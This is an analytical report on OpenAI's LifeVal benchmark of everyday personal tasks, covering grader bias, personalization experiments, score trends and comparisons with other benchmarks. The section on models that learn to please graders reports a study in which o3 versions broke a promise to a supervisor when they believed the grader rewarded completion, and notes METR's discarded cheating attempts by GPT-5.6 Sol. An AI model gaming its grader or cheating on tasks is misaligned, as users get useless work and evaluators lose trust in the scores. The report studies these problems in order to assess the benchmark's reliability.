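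The state diff doesn't help with criteria that require judgement, such as whether a summary for a new doctor includes the important parts of a medical history. Pombal and colleagues found that bias varied widely with the subject of a criterion and was relatively low for criteria about following instructions. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of LifeVal's points depend on the state diff and how many on the grader's judgement, so nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the total effect of the bias.

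If GPT-5.6 grades all five OpenAI models too high by the same amount, the gaps between their scores are still about right. If it grades only its own work too high, its score is inflated compared with the other four, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over it is larger than the scores show.

Research on related models doesn't settle which is more likely. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own family by an average of 1.27 places, but that figure includes each judge's own answers. In the HealthBench experiment, GPT-5 overrated itself but slightly underrated gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. In OpenAI's human check, GPT-5.6 graded its close relative GPT-5.5 only 0.59 points higher than people did, which is some reassurance about that model.

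A panel of judge models from different companies would reduce the problem, though Pombal and colleagues found that some of it remained. Sending the task writers' ChatGPT histories to a rival company would raise privacy concerns, but OpenAI could run other developers' open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers.

### How other benchmarks checked their graders

OpenAI was more cautious about the automated grader for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. That grader predicts whether an expert would prefer the model's product or a human's. A preference for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, and agreement on each product is:

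agreement = 1 − |human score − automated score|

*GDPval* reports that the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time on average, compared with 70.8% between two experts. Picking winners at random would give 50%. The grader, which used GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, and the paper links this to self-preference. OpenAI said in 2025 that the grader wasn't reliable enough to replace experts. In LifeVal, an automated grader produced all the model scores.

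ImpactBench, an MIT-led benchmark, tests whether AI models support or undermine people's wellbeing. Its grader is GPT-5.6 Luna, another model from the same family as LifeVal's grader. Luna reads a simulated conversation and decides whether a specific behaviour occurred, such as encouraging a user to keep a secret from their parents. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that Luna's verdict matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667.

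Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

ImpactBench's raw agreement of 83.3% and kappa of about 0.667 imply chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) is about 0.667. When chance agreement is higher, similar raw agreement gives a lower kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 agreed with the reference verdicts on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, 83.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.457. Chance agreement there must have been about 70%.

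LifeVal would have a similar problem if OpenAI published only raw agreement on rubric items. Suppose people and GPT-5.6 each passed 84% of the items. They would agree on about 73% of the items by chance, so 90% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.63.

The quality of the human verdicts matters too. ImpactBench's outside experts gave 297 ratings on 18 criteria, and they often agreed poorly with one another. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* puts their agreement between 0.121 and 0.538 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. ImpactBench may also have a self-preference problem, because its two highest-scoring models are GPT-5.6 Terra and the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. They may deserve those places, but the experts' check is too small to rule out favouritism.

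Two other benchmarks provide closer comparisons with LifeVal. *MKA* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks, reports how often its grader agrees with people on individual criteria, a figure LifeVal doesn't report. The grader agreed with people 96.2% of the time, and people agreed with one another 99.8%. *MKA* uses GDPval's agreement formula, but its grader isn't necessarily better than GDPval's, because deciding whether a report meets one criterion is much easier than deciding which of two reports an expert would prefer.

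*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares partial-credit scores, as OpenAI did for LifeVal. Its automated judge gave scores 6.4 percentage points higher than people did on average, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54. The human graders also often disagreed with each other.

| Benchmark | What the graders decided | Automated grader and people | People with one another |
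|---|---|---|---|
| LifeVal | Share of rubric points earned | Means 0.59 points apart, correlation 0.864 | Not reported |
| GDPval | Which of two products is better | 65.7% agreement | 70.8% agreement |
| ImpactBench | Whether a behaviour occurred | 83.3% agreement, kappa 0.667 | Alpha from 0.121 to 0.538 |
| *MKA* | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 96.2% agreement | 99.8% agreement |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Partial-credit score | 40% of scores within 10 points, rank correlation 0.54 | 46.7% of scores within 10 points |

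LifeVal's 83.61% is the average grade people gave GPT-5.5, whereas ImpactBench's similar 83.3% is a rate of agreement. LifeVal's correlation between automated and human grades can't be converted into a rate of agreement. A grader that gave every rollout exactly 10 points more than people did would correlate perfectly with them but never give the same grade.

LifeVal's grader did better than the business benchmark's on both average leniency and correlation, although the two benchmarks used different kinds of correlation. This is encouraging, and clear rubrics and state diffs may well explain the better results. But unlike LifeVal's check, the other benchmarks' checks included some comparison between people, which shows how much agreement we can reasonably expect from a machine.

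### Models that learn to please graders

A grader can agree with people and still reward the wrong behaviour if models learn to aim for its approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

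The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. With a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the model had become much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

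The experiment didn't involve LifeVal, and these versions of o3 weren't finished products. But it suggests a weakness in OpenAI's human check. To score well on LifeVal, a model could guess what the rubric was likely to contain and fill its answer with anything that might earn a point. A parent who asked for a simple meal plan might get 12 pages of nutritional advice. People grading this answer with the same rubric would have to award the same points, so their grades would match GPT-5.6's even if the parent found the plan useless. A better test would be to ask the task writers, without showing them the rubric or the score, whether they would have been happy with the result.

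More direct forms of cheating can also distort a benchmark. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. After discarding the attempts in which the model cheated, METR had no data left for several informative long tasks. It estimated 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. LifeVal's hack grader is meant to catch one kind of cheating, but Yang and colleagues do not report having people check its verdicts.

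Newer models may still tend to please graders. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the model seemed very good at pursuing what an AI grader would value, which might not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, not an experimental result, and it isn't about LifeVal or GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI tested on the benchmark.

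## How much does knowing the user affect the result?

LifeVal scores depend heavily on personal facts, but mainly on those the task writer supplies with the task. In an experiment where OpenAI removed the user's past conversations and memories, scores fell much less than they did without the supplied facts.

### Taking the context away

Yang and colleagues ran one model on the tasks under four conditions, at several levels of reasoning effort. They describe the experiment in an appendix.

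| Condition | What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | None |
| No history | The model lost the past conversations and memories | A much smaller drop than from losing the additional task context |
| No additional task context | The model lost the facts the writer had supplied directly | A substantial drop at every reasoning effort |
| Additional task context moved | The same facts appeared inside past conversations instead | About as large a drop as from deleting them |

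Deleting the additional task context was bound to lower scores, because those facts aren't available anywhere else. Even a model with a perfect memory couldn't have recovered them, so 凤凰网 is wrong to treat the drop as a sign that AI is forgetful and might overlook a flight preference the user mentioned once, three years ago.

The evidence for forgetfulness comes from moving the facts about the user into old conversations. In the invented nanny search, for example, the additional task context says that the nanny will have to drive the daughter to swimming lessons. In the baseline, the model gets this fact along with the request. In the moved version, the parent might mention it halfway through an old conversation about swimming goggles. A model that searched the history perfectly would do equally well in both versions, but the score of OpenAI's model fell about as much as if the facts had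 been removed.

Some of that loss may occur because giving the model a fact directly also hints that the fact is relevant. When the same fact is one remark among thousands in an old conversation, the model has to search for it without being told that it exists.

The small effect of removing the history is harder to interpret. The tasks may need little from it, or they may need a lot that the model couldn't find. If a model overlooks the conversation in which the parent mentions leaving home at 7:15 on Tuesdays, deleting that conversation won't lower its score. Removing the history could lower a better model's score far more.

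OpenAI could separate these explanations by giving the model the relevant excerpts directly, since the writers had already identified them. If scores then rose well above the baseline, that would mean the history matters and the model had been failing to use it.

### Success by source

Yang and colleagues also used the writers' source labels to select the individual rubric criteria that relied on exactly one of three personal sources. They then calculated how often the model met those criteria.

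| Source of the personal information | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Past conversations | 33.3% |
| Memories | 47.8% |
| Additional task context, supplied directly | 55.8% |
| Additional task context, moved into past conversations | 41.5% |

The model's success rate fell by 14.3 percentage points, or about a quarter, when it had to find the facts itself instead of being given them directly. Even when given the facts, it fell short 44.2% of the time, so finding information wasn't its only problem. It may have ignored some facts or failed for other reasons. To recommend three nannies who can drive, for example, it has to know that driving matters and check the CVs.

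The gap between past conversations and memories is weaker evidence, because the two rates come from different criteria, which may not be equally hard. A gap in this direction still makes sense, because a model can read the short memories in full, and OpenAI designed the memory feature so that new conversations wouldn't have to start from scratch.

The table doesn't give the success rate when OpenAI deleted the additional task context altogether, so we can't tell how much of the 41.5% came from finding the moved facts. A model that doesn't know the nanny has to drive may still pick three drivers, because most of the candidates can drive. Moving the facts lowered overall scores by about as much as deleting them, so much of the 41.5% could come from luck, sensible guesses or information from elsewhere.

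### How the model searched

Yang and colleagues then inspected some of the successes, choosing criteria that supposedly relied only on past conversations and that the model had met every time. For each, they checked whether the model had opened the conversations, found the relevant information and used it correctly, and whether it could have got the information another way.

In every case reviewed, the model could have succeeded without reading the conversations, because the information it needed was either elsewhere in the task or clear from their titles. A title such as "Going part-time next term", for instance, would reveal a student's plans. Even the model's most consistent successes therefore didn't show that it had recalled anything from the conversations themselves.

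This inspection shows that some of the writers' labels were wrong, so the 33.3% probably overstates how well the model uses past conversations. The model may still have found the right conversation for some of the criteria that it met only occasionally, which the inspection didn't cover. Criteria that a model meets every time are the most likely to be easy to meet without recalling anything.

The model did search the history, including in attempts that failed, but often by keyword. In the example that Yang and colleagues reproduce, it searched for eight terms, including "graduate assistant", "dissertation credits" and the code of a linguistics course, and asked for the first 300 matching lines. The search ignored capital letters and would have found both "full-time" and "full time", but it would have missed a message such as "I'm only taking two classes so that I can look after Mum", which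 could matter a great deal to the student's registration.

The command also searched the reference files before the conversations, so if a word like "registration" appeared often enough in the files, those matches could fill all 300 lines, leaving no room for old messages.

Keyword searches work when the model searches for words the user used. But people often mention personal facts while talking about something else. For example, a user might mention a peanut allergy in a conversation about airline meals, and a model planning dinner might miss it by searching for "recipe" and "dinner".

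### Does LifeVal test personalization?

LifeVal tests whether a model can tailor its work to a particular person when it has the relevant facts. The experiment provides much weaker evidence that a high score means the model remembers its user.

In the invented nanny rubric, only five of the 20 points depend on the old conversation or the memory about the dog. A model that opened neither could still earn the other 15 points, or 75%, and might gain more by luck.

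GPT-6 Astra's overall score sets a rough limit on how much of the credit can come from criteria that rely on past conversations. The model missed 19.4% of the available credit. If it met those criteria only a third of the time, they could be worth at most about 29% of the credit, even if it made no other mistakes. Their true share is probably much smaller.

Ordinary users don't usually write out all the relevant facts before asking for help. Those who expect ChatGPT to remember them may get worse results than the headline score suggests.

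It is hard to say how large the difference would be, because the text of the appendix doesn't include the model's name or its score in each condition. The "substantial" drop could be five points or 25. The text also omits the number of criteria behind each success rate, the number that the researchers inspected, and any margins of error. If only 30 yes-or-no criteria relied on past conversations, with one attempt at each, the 33.3% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and the gap between conversations and memories could easily be due to chance.

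Publishing a separate score for the personal criteria would also be useful, because the overall score could rise for years without recall improving.

### Invented users and shopping histories

Three other benchmarks help show whether the weakness is specific to LifeVal. PersonalWAB, introduced in *Large Language Models Empowered Personalized Web Agents* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024), uses the shopping histories of 1,000 Amazon customers. *Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) uses a year of invented web browsing for each of 50 invented people. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses AI-written past conversations for ten users.

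| Benchmark | User history | Requests | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeVal | Real ChatGPT conversations and memories | Written by the user | The user's own rubric |
| PersonalWAB | Real purchases and reviews, with AI-written profiles | Written by AI | A product the user liked, or a review they wrote |
| Persona2Web | AI-written browsing records, about 2,000 per person | Deliberately vague | The preferences in the invented profile |
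| PERMA | AI-written conversations | Everyday requests that don't restate the preferences | The preferences in the invented history |

Persona2Web finds much the same weakness as LifeVal. A typical request asks for doctors in "my usual area" who match "my preferred provider gender", without specifying either. Agents never succeeded without the user's browsing history, and succeeded at most 13% of the time with it. The zero success rate is partly due to the scoring, which gives full marks only if the agent consults the right records, so a lucky guess can't count as a success.

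Kim and colleagues ran the closest parallel to LifeVal's experiment when they replaced the browsing history with a profile that stated the same preferences outright. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 13% to 25% or 27%, depending on when it consulted the profile. The agents had trouble both finding and using information. One failed to infer that a user's favourite baseball team was the Baltimore Orioles, because the history mentioned the team several times but never called it a favourite. Another found that the user lived in Los Angeles but then searched without setting the location.

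However, the exact percentages are unreliable. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test about three months later, GPT-4.1's success rate was only about 2%, although its scores for identifying preferences had risen slightly. They don't explain the fall. The benefit of an explicit profile is more convincing because it also appeared in the scores for personalization.

PersonalWAB's results look similar but are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored 0.355 out of 1 without the customer's shopping history and 0.356 with the relevant parts of it. But the search requests often described the product's brand or features, so the model could do well without knowing the customer. For recommendations, where the requests were vaguer, the history raised the score from zero to 0.03. It also made the model much more likely to choose the recommendation tool instead of the search tool, but the recommended products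 were still usually wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do with the same history.

PERMA reports more encouraging results. The best models answered 88% of multiple-choice questions about a single topic correctly when given the whole history, about 34,000 tokens (chunks of text). Systems that retrieved only parts of the history satisfied the simulated user with their first reply 46% to 55% of the time, and 20% to 33% of the time when a request combined several topics, such as flights and restaurants.

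The whole gap can't be attributed to retrieval, because the 88% came from a stronger model and an easier kind of test. On the same single-topic multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 78% when it read everything, 66% with the worst retrieval system and 81% with the best. In PERMA, Liu and colleagues found that choosing a suitable answer from a list was much easier than writing one, as LifeVal requires models to do.

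The best system in that test organized past conversations into structured memories rather than only retrieving pieces of them. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark built from detailed browsing trails, also found that structured memories worked better than the other memory methods it tested, though managing the history and working out preferences remained difficult. LifeVal's higher success rate for memories than for conversations fits this pattern.

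### Are real histories better?

Real histories have one advantage over invented ones because they come from people who know what they wanted. If an AI model invents someone who prefers female doctors, the benchmark can check whether an agent chose a female doctor, but nobody can say whether that person would have cared more about getting an earlier appointment. Real people also change their minds, leave things unsaid and ask questions for their friends. Persona2Web imitates some of this by changing or cancelling about 10% of its records.

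Liu and colleagues warn that AI-written conversations can follow predictable templates, which makes facts easier to find and inflates scores. LifeVal's success rates are consistent with this, since the model did better on facts that OpenAI inserted into conversations than on facts already there. But when Liu and colleagues rewrote their users' messages in the style of real ones, the retrieval systems did about as well as before, so wording may matter less than the other ways real histories are messy.

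Shopping records show what people bought, so a benchmark that uses them doesn't have to invent preferences. *APeB* (2026) uses real sessions in which shoppers reworded their searches and compared many products before ordering. Each session therefore includes both the vague first search and the final choice. A purchase is still weaker evidence than a LifeVal rubric, because the shopper may have regretted it.

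Invented histories are better for finding out why a model failed. Their makers know where they put each fact and can check that it appears nowhere else. OpenAI lacked that control over its writers' histories, and its inspection found information where the writers hadn't expected it. Researchers can also publish invented histories, as Kim and colleagues did, so that others can repeat the test.

When OpenAI moved the additional task context into real conversations, it knew which facts it had inserted, and the model had to find them among a real person's messages. OpenAI could make this a stronger test of memory by inserting each fact in several ways, from a plain statement to a passing hint, and comparing the results with those it gets when the fact is deleted.

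## What do the scores show?

OpenAI's models got much better at LifeVal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and have improved more slowly since. Park took the exact scores from the data behind the announcement's charts. All of them are for models running at xhigh, the second-highest level of reasoning effort.

| Model | Release date | Score | Gain (percentage points) | Share of missing credit recovered |
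|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 49.3% | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 73.0% | 23.8 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 77.4% | 4.4 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 80.0% | 2.5 | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 80.6% | 0.6 | 3% |

Park calculated the gains before rounding, so some differ by 0.1 from the gaps between the rounded scores. The last column compares each gain with the credit the previous model missed. GPT-5.4 recovered nearly half of what GPT-5.2 missed, but GPT-6 Astra recovered only 3% of what GPT-5.6 missed, so having less left to gain doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Some of the remaining credit may be impossible to earn, for instance because a criterion is faulty or a fee has changed in the stored copy of the web.

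Yang and colleagues credit the progress since GPT-5.2 to better training in using computers, browsers and connectors, which link a model to a user's other apps. They don't break this down by model.

All five models are OpenAI's, and the list leaves out several of its recent ones. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol came out in September, before the announcement, but Park didn't find them in the charts. The paper has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra either. Other current models may therefore score higher than 80.6%.

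### What a higher score costs

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra also have a max setting for reasoning effort. At max, GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% at an estimated cost of $9.65 per rollout, and GPT-6 Astra scored 82.5% at $20.04. Moving from xhigh to max added 2.6 points for GPT-5.6 and 1.9 for GPT-6 Astra, three or four times the gap between the two models at xhigh.

The costs are what a developer would pay to run the tasks through OpenAI's API, its paid interface for other companies' software. Park found that GPT-6 Astra cost 1.9 to 2.4 times as much as GPT-5.6 at the same reasoning effort. OpenAI acknowledges in a chart caption that GPT-5.6 performs about as well for roughly half the price. One run of all 169 tasks at max effort would cost about $1,630 with GPT-5.6 and $3,390 with GPT-6 Astra.

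Whether $10 is a good price depends on the task. It is very little to pay for help choosing a nanny. But a household that paid $9.65 for each weekly grocery order would spend about $500 a year, nearly twice the $267 that the average person in OpenAI's survey would have paid for perfect help with all their shopping. The comparison is rough because a grocery order probably costs less than the average task, and ordinary ChatGPT users don't pay by the task.

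The models also had plenty of time, up to eight hours per rollout. Yang and colleagues don't report how many rollouts reached that limit or how they scored the ones that did. The paper plots scores against the times OpenAI observed, whereas the announcement gave only estimated times.

### What the error bars leave out

Yang and colleagues calculated the 95% confidence intervals in the paper's charts by bootstrapping. This method estimates how much a result depends on luck by repeatedly drawing samples from the collected scores.

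Suppose a model attempts a task three times and scores 100%, 80% and 60%. The computer picks three scores at random from this list and can pick the same one more than once. It might get 80%, 80% and 60%, which average 73.3%. It does the same for every other task, then averages the 169 results to get one possible LifeVal score. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these scores.

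This covers the luck of individual attempts, such as whether the model happened to open the right email. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), another benchmark of everyday tasks, gives an idea of how large that luck is. GPT-5.5 attempted each of its tasks three times, and its scores on the same task had an average standard deviation of 10 points. If LifeVal had the same spread and three attempts per task, the margin of error would be:

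1.96 × 10 ÷ √(3 × 169) ≈ 0.9 points

The bootstrap leaves out the luck of which tasks OpenAI chose. Every possible score it generates uses the same 169 tasks, so it can't show how the model would have done on 169 others. The margin for that depends on how much a model's results vary from task to task, which Yang and colleagues don't report. The comparison of partial credit with pass marks assumed a standard deviation of 25 points between tasks, which gives:

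standard error = 25 ÷ √169 = 25 ÷ 13 ≈ 1.9 points

margin of error = 1.96 × 1.9 ≈ 3.8 points

GPT-6 Astra's score would then range from about 77% to 84%. The range would be wider still if several tasks came from the same writer and resembled one another. Judging how a model does on everyday tasks in general requires these wider intervals, though OpenAI's narrower ones are fine for judging it on the benchmark's particular tasks.

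### Is GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6?

A margin of 3.8 points doesn't mean that every gap smaller than that is meaningless. All five models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered all their scores and left the gaps between them mostly unchanged. The best way to compare two models is to take the difference between their scores on each task and see how much those differences vary. If both models have a standard deviation of 25 points and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the calculation is:

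standard deviation of the differences = 25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 15.8 points

margin of error for the gap = 1.96 × 15.8 ÷ 13 ≈ 2.4 points

If each model had attempted a different set of 169 tasks, the margin would be about 5.3 points.

On these assumptions, the gains of 23.8 and 4.4 points are clearly larger than chance would explain, and the gain of 2.5 points is borderline. The 0.6-point gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra is far too small to show that either is better. The margin would fall below 0.6 points only if the correlation were about 0.99, but if attempts varied as much as they did in VibeLifeBench, that random variation alone would keep the correlation below about 0.95. At a correlation of 0.8, OpenAI would need nearly 2,700 tasks to reduce the margin to 0.6 points.

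The two models are effectively tied on LifeVal. Their order reverses at max effort, where GPT-5.6 leads by 0.1 points, and even a slight bias by GPT-5.6 towards its own work could account for either gap.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tie on LifeVal, but GPT-6 Astra does better on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that, like LifeVal, gives partial credit. OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that it scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The ways the models fail on LifeVal may help explain why GPT-6 Astra's advantage doesn't show up there.

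### How the models lose points

Yang and colleagues sorted the missed credit by type of failure. GPT-5.2 was the only model that ran out of tokens while attempting the tasks, which left the user with no final answer. Part of the score increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 therefore probably came from finishing more of the tasks.

The type of failure that has changed least is "Incorrect information or recommendation", such as recommending a kindergarten that closes before the parent finishes work. It has persisted despite training in computer use, perhaps because a model can use a website perfectly and still choose the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues note that the models often miss key information in personal conversations, which fits the weak recall they found in their personalization experiment.

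Two other failures became more common with GPT-6 Astra: leaving a required action undone, and reporting that it couldn't find or verify some information. If these failures increased compared with GPT-5.6, other failures must have decreased by slightly more, since GPT-6 Astra missed slightly less credit overall. For example, GPT-5.6 might have lost 4 of its 20 missing points in these two ways, and GPT-6 Astra 7 of its 19.4. Losses from all other failures would then have fallen by more than a fifth, from 16 points to 12.4, while total losses fell by only 0.6 points.

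Yang and colleagues link the increase to alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. They call GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's most aligned model yet, and link both failures to the limits it sets on what it will do or assert. According to OpenAI, the model asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. On an internal safety test of computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, its failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also made misleading claims about its own capabilities about a third as often as Sol.

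A more careful model could easily lose points on LifeVal, since a user apparently can't answer a request for permission during a rollout. But OpenAI's explanation is also flattering, and the published results don't establish it. A model that couldn't use a payment page would leave the same unfinished order as one that stopped to ask permission to spend $400. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to read the unfinished attempts and count how many stopped for a good reason, and Yang and colleagues don't report such a count.

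### Should a careful model lose points?

The meaning of a low score depends on why the model stopped. In the benefits example, the user's files might contain two payslips for the same month with different incomes. A model that filled in the rest of the form, left the income blank and asked which payslip was right would be doing what most people want. Under the invented 20-point rubric, it would lose four points for the income and five for not submitting the form, and score 55%. A model that picked a payslip at random and submitted the form would score 100% if it guessed right and 80% if it guessed wrong, for an average of 90%.

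If OpenAI used a rubric like that to decide how to improve its models, it would encourage them to guess on applications that families depend on.

But a model should lose points for some kinds of caution. If the facts are clear and the user has asked the model to submit the form, stopping to ask "Shall I submit it?" is a failure, because the user might not see the question until after the deadline. An assistant that asked for confirmation at every step would also save people very little time.

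A task writer could award points only for submission when the facts are clear and the user has given permission. If the facts conflict, a clear question would earn the points and a guess would earn none. OpenAI could also add a simulated user who answers questions, so that a careful model could ask about the payslips and then finish the job. The score would then show whether the model asks at the right times, which matters a great deal in an assistant with access to someone's money.

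### Harder tests of personal assistants

OpenAI's models do much worse on several other tests of everyday help. *Claw-Anything* (2026) gives an agent access to a simulated person's digital life, including months of activity records and an average of about ten services per task. VibeLifeBench, by Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, has 200 tasks set in simulated worlds that keep changing, typically over about four weeks. *ClawBench* (2026) has an agent carry out 153 everyday online tasks in a web browser.

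| Benchmark | Model | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeVal | GPT-5.5 | 77.4% | Average share of rubric points |
| Claw-Anything | GPT-5.5 | 65% | Average score with partial credit |
| Claw-Anything | GPT-5.5 | 34.5% | Attempts that passed |
| Claw-Anything | GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | Tasks passed in all three attempts |
| VibeLifeBench | GPT-5.5 | 30.1% | Average share of weighted checks passed |
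| LifeVal | GPT-5.4 | 73.0% | Average share of rubric points |
| ClawBench | GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | Tasks completed |

Much of the difference between scores on LifeVal and Claw-Anything comes from how the two benchmarks grade tasks. LifeVal's score isn't a completion rate. GPT-5.5's pass rate on Claw-Anything is 43 points below its LifeVal score, but its partial-credit score on Claw-Anything is only 12 points below. Even if every passing attempt earned full marks, the failed attempts must have averaged at least about 47%. The most common problem was that agents found the relevant information but failed to act on it successfully.

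The remaining 12 points could have many causes. Claw-Anything deliberately fills its records with irrelevant events and contradictions, and it includes work tasks, which LifeVal leaves out. Some of its tasks require a simulated Android phone. GPT-5.5 passed 40.2% of its attempts at tasks that needed only text commands, but 17.3% of its attempts at tasks that also needed the phone.

When the researchers removed the activity records in one Claw-Anything experiment, the success rate fell from 21% to zero. Removing the past conversations and memories in LifeVal had a much smaller effect.

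VibeLifeBench also gives partial credit, so its scores need a different explanation. One of its tasks is to plan a 20-day trip to Japan with the user's parents. The mother's passport expires too soon, the father's insulin requires a doctor's letter, and a phishing email asks for a fee to speed up a visa. The user doesn't mention these problems, so the agent has to spot them itself.

The agent also isn't notified of about a fifth of the simulated world's 7,453 scripted events, such as a flight delay that appears on the airline's system. An agent that booked the flight correctly but never checked it again would lose points later. Yang and colleagues don't describe anything that changes by itself while a model works on a LifeVal task, so the scores are weak evidence of whether an assistant can look after something for a month.

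The length of VibeLifeBench's tasks explains only part of the low scores. GPT-5.5 passed 47.4% of the checks on individual stages in the first third of the timeline and 33.1% in the last third, so it failed more than half of them even early on. Its results also varied by subject, from 60.2% for shopping to 13.5% for renting a home.

VibeLifeBench's weighting lowers the scores further. Safety checks carry the largest weights, so an agent can't make up for leaking someone's passport details by doing many small things well. Agents also get credit on these checks for refusing or asking when they lack permission, which partly addresses a problem LifeVal's rubrics may have in grading careful models.

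Some of VibeLifeBench's other requirements may be too strict. The researchers found that all seven models almost never passed the checks for leaving a lasting record that linked one stage to another. The models wrote notes, but rarely in the form the checks required. A family that reached Japan with valid passports and the right letter for the insulin might not care how the agent had organized its notes. GPT-5.5's score of 30.1% may therefore understate how useful it would be.

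The other six models also did badly on VibeLifeBench, scoring from 21.1% to 32.5%, so the low scores aren't limited to OpenAI's models. Even with partial credit, scores on simpler work aren't always high. *LifeSearch* (2026) tests online research for everyday life and work, with 203 tasks in Chinese and English and about 20 criteria per task. The best of the 12 agents tested scored 63.4%.

The tests alone can't show how much each difference in design contributes to the gap in scores. Claw-Anything and VibeLifeBench also came out before GPT-6 Astra, which may do better on both. Still, GPT-5.5's results make it hard to defend 77.4% as a general measure of how well it handles everyday life. It did well on tasks that made a clear request, supplied most of the essential facts and gave partial credit for unfinished work, but much worse when it had to notice problems by itself over several weeks.

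### Can outsiders check the results?

Researchers outside OpenAI would need LifeVal's tasks, rubrics, simulated sites and grading code to repeat the test or check whether its rubrics are too lenient, and the paper doesn't announce a release of any of them. VibeLifeBench's makers promise to publish their tasks, environments and evaluation software, which would let other researchers find out whether its checks are too strict.

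Testing only OpenAI's models also makes the scores hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra's result would be ordinary if every leading model scored around 80% but remarkable if the others scored 50%. The harder tests don't give a consistent ranking of companies either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points on VibeLifeBench, but on Claw-Anything the share of attempts that GPT-5.5 passed was 2.7 points higher than the older Claude Opus 4.7's.

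OpenAI can run rival models on its private tests. Its launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a 9.5% failure rate for Claude Fable 5.1 on an internal safety test. This is harder with LifeVal because the writers' ChatGPT histories are private, but OpenAI could at least test open-weight models on its own computers.

The remaining concern is that OpenAI used LifeVal to guide the development of the models it tested. Claw-Anything shows how much a model can gain from training on similar tasks. It trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, on 1,500 successful attempts at tasks from the same automated process that produced the test. The training tasks involved different simulated people, so the model hadn't seen the answers. Its pass rate still rose from 9.8% to 33.5%, close to GPT-5.5's. The model probably learned some things that were useful elsewhere, but few people would conclude that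 it had become nearly as good an assistant as GPT-5.5.

Yang and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI trained its models on tasks or simulated sites like LifeVal's. The latest results give some reason to doubt that OpenAI tuned GPT-6 Astra closely to the benchmark. Close tuning should have raised LifeVal scores faster than scores on outside tests, but GPT-6 Astra gained 6.9 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 and almost nothing over GPT-5.6 on LifeVal. These results don't show how much of the earlier 23.8-point jump came from general improvement and how much from practice on similar tasks.

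OpenAI could test whether the improvement extends beyond LifeVal's current tasks by collecting new tasks from new writers and keeping them from the teams that develop the models. If GPT-5.4 also beat GPT-5.2 by about 24 points on those tasks, the improvement would be much more likely to carry over to people's own errands.
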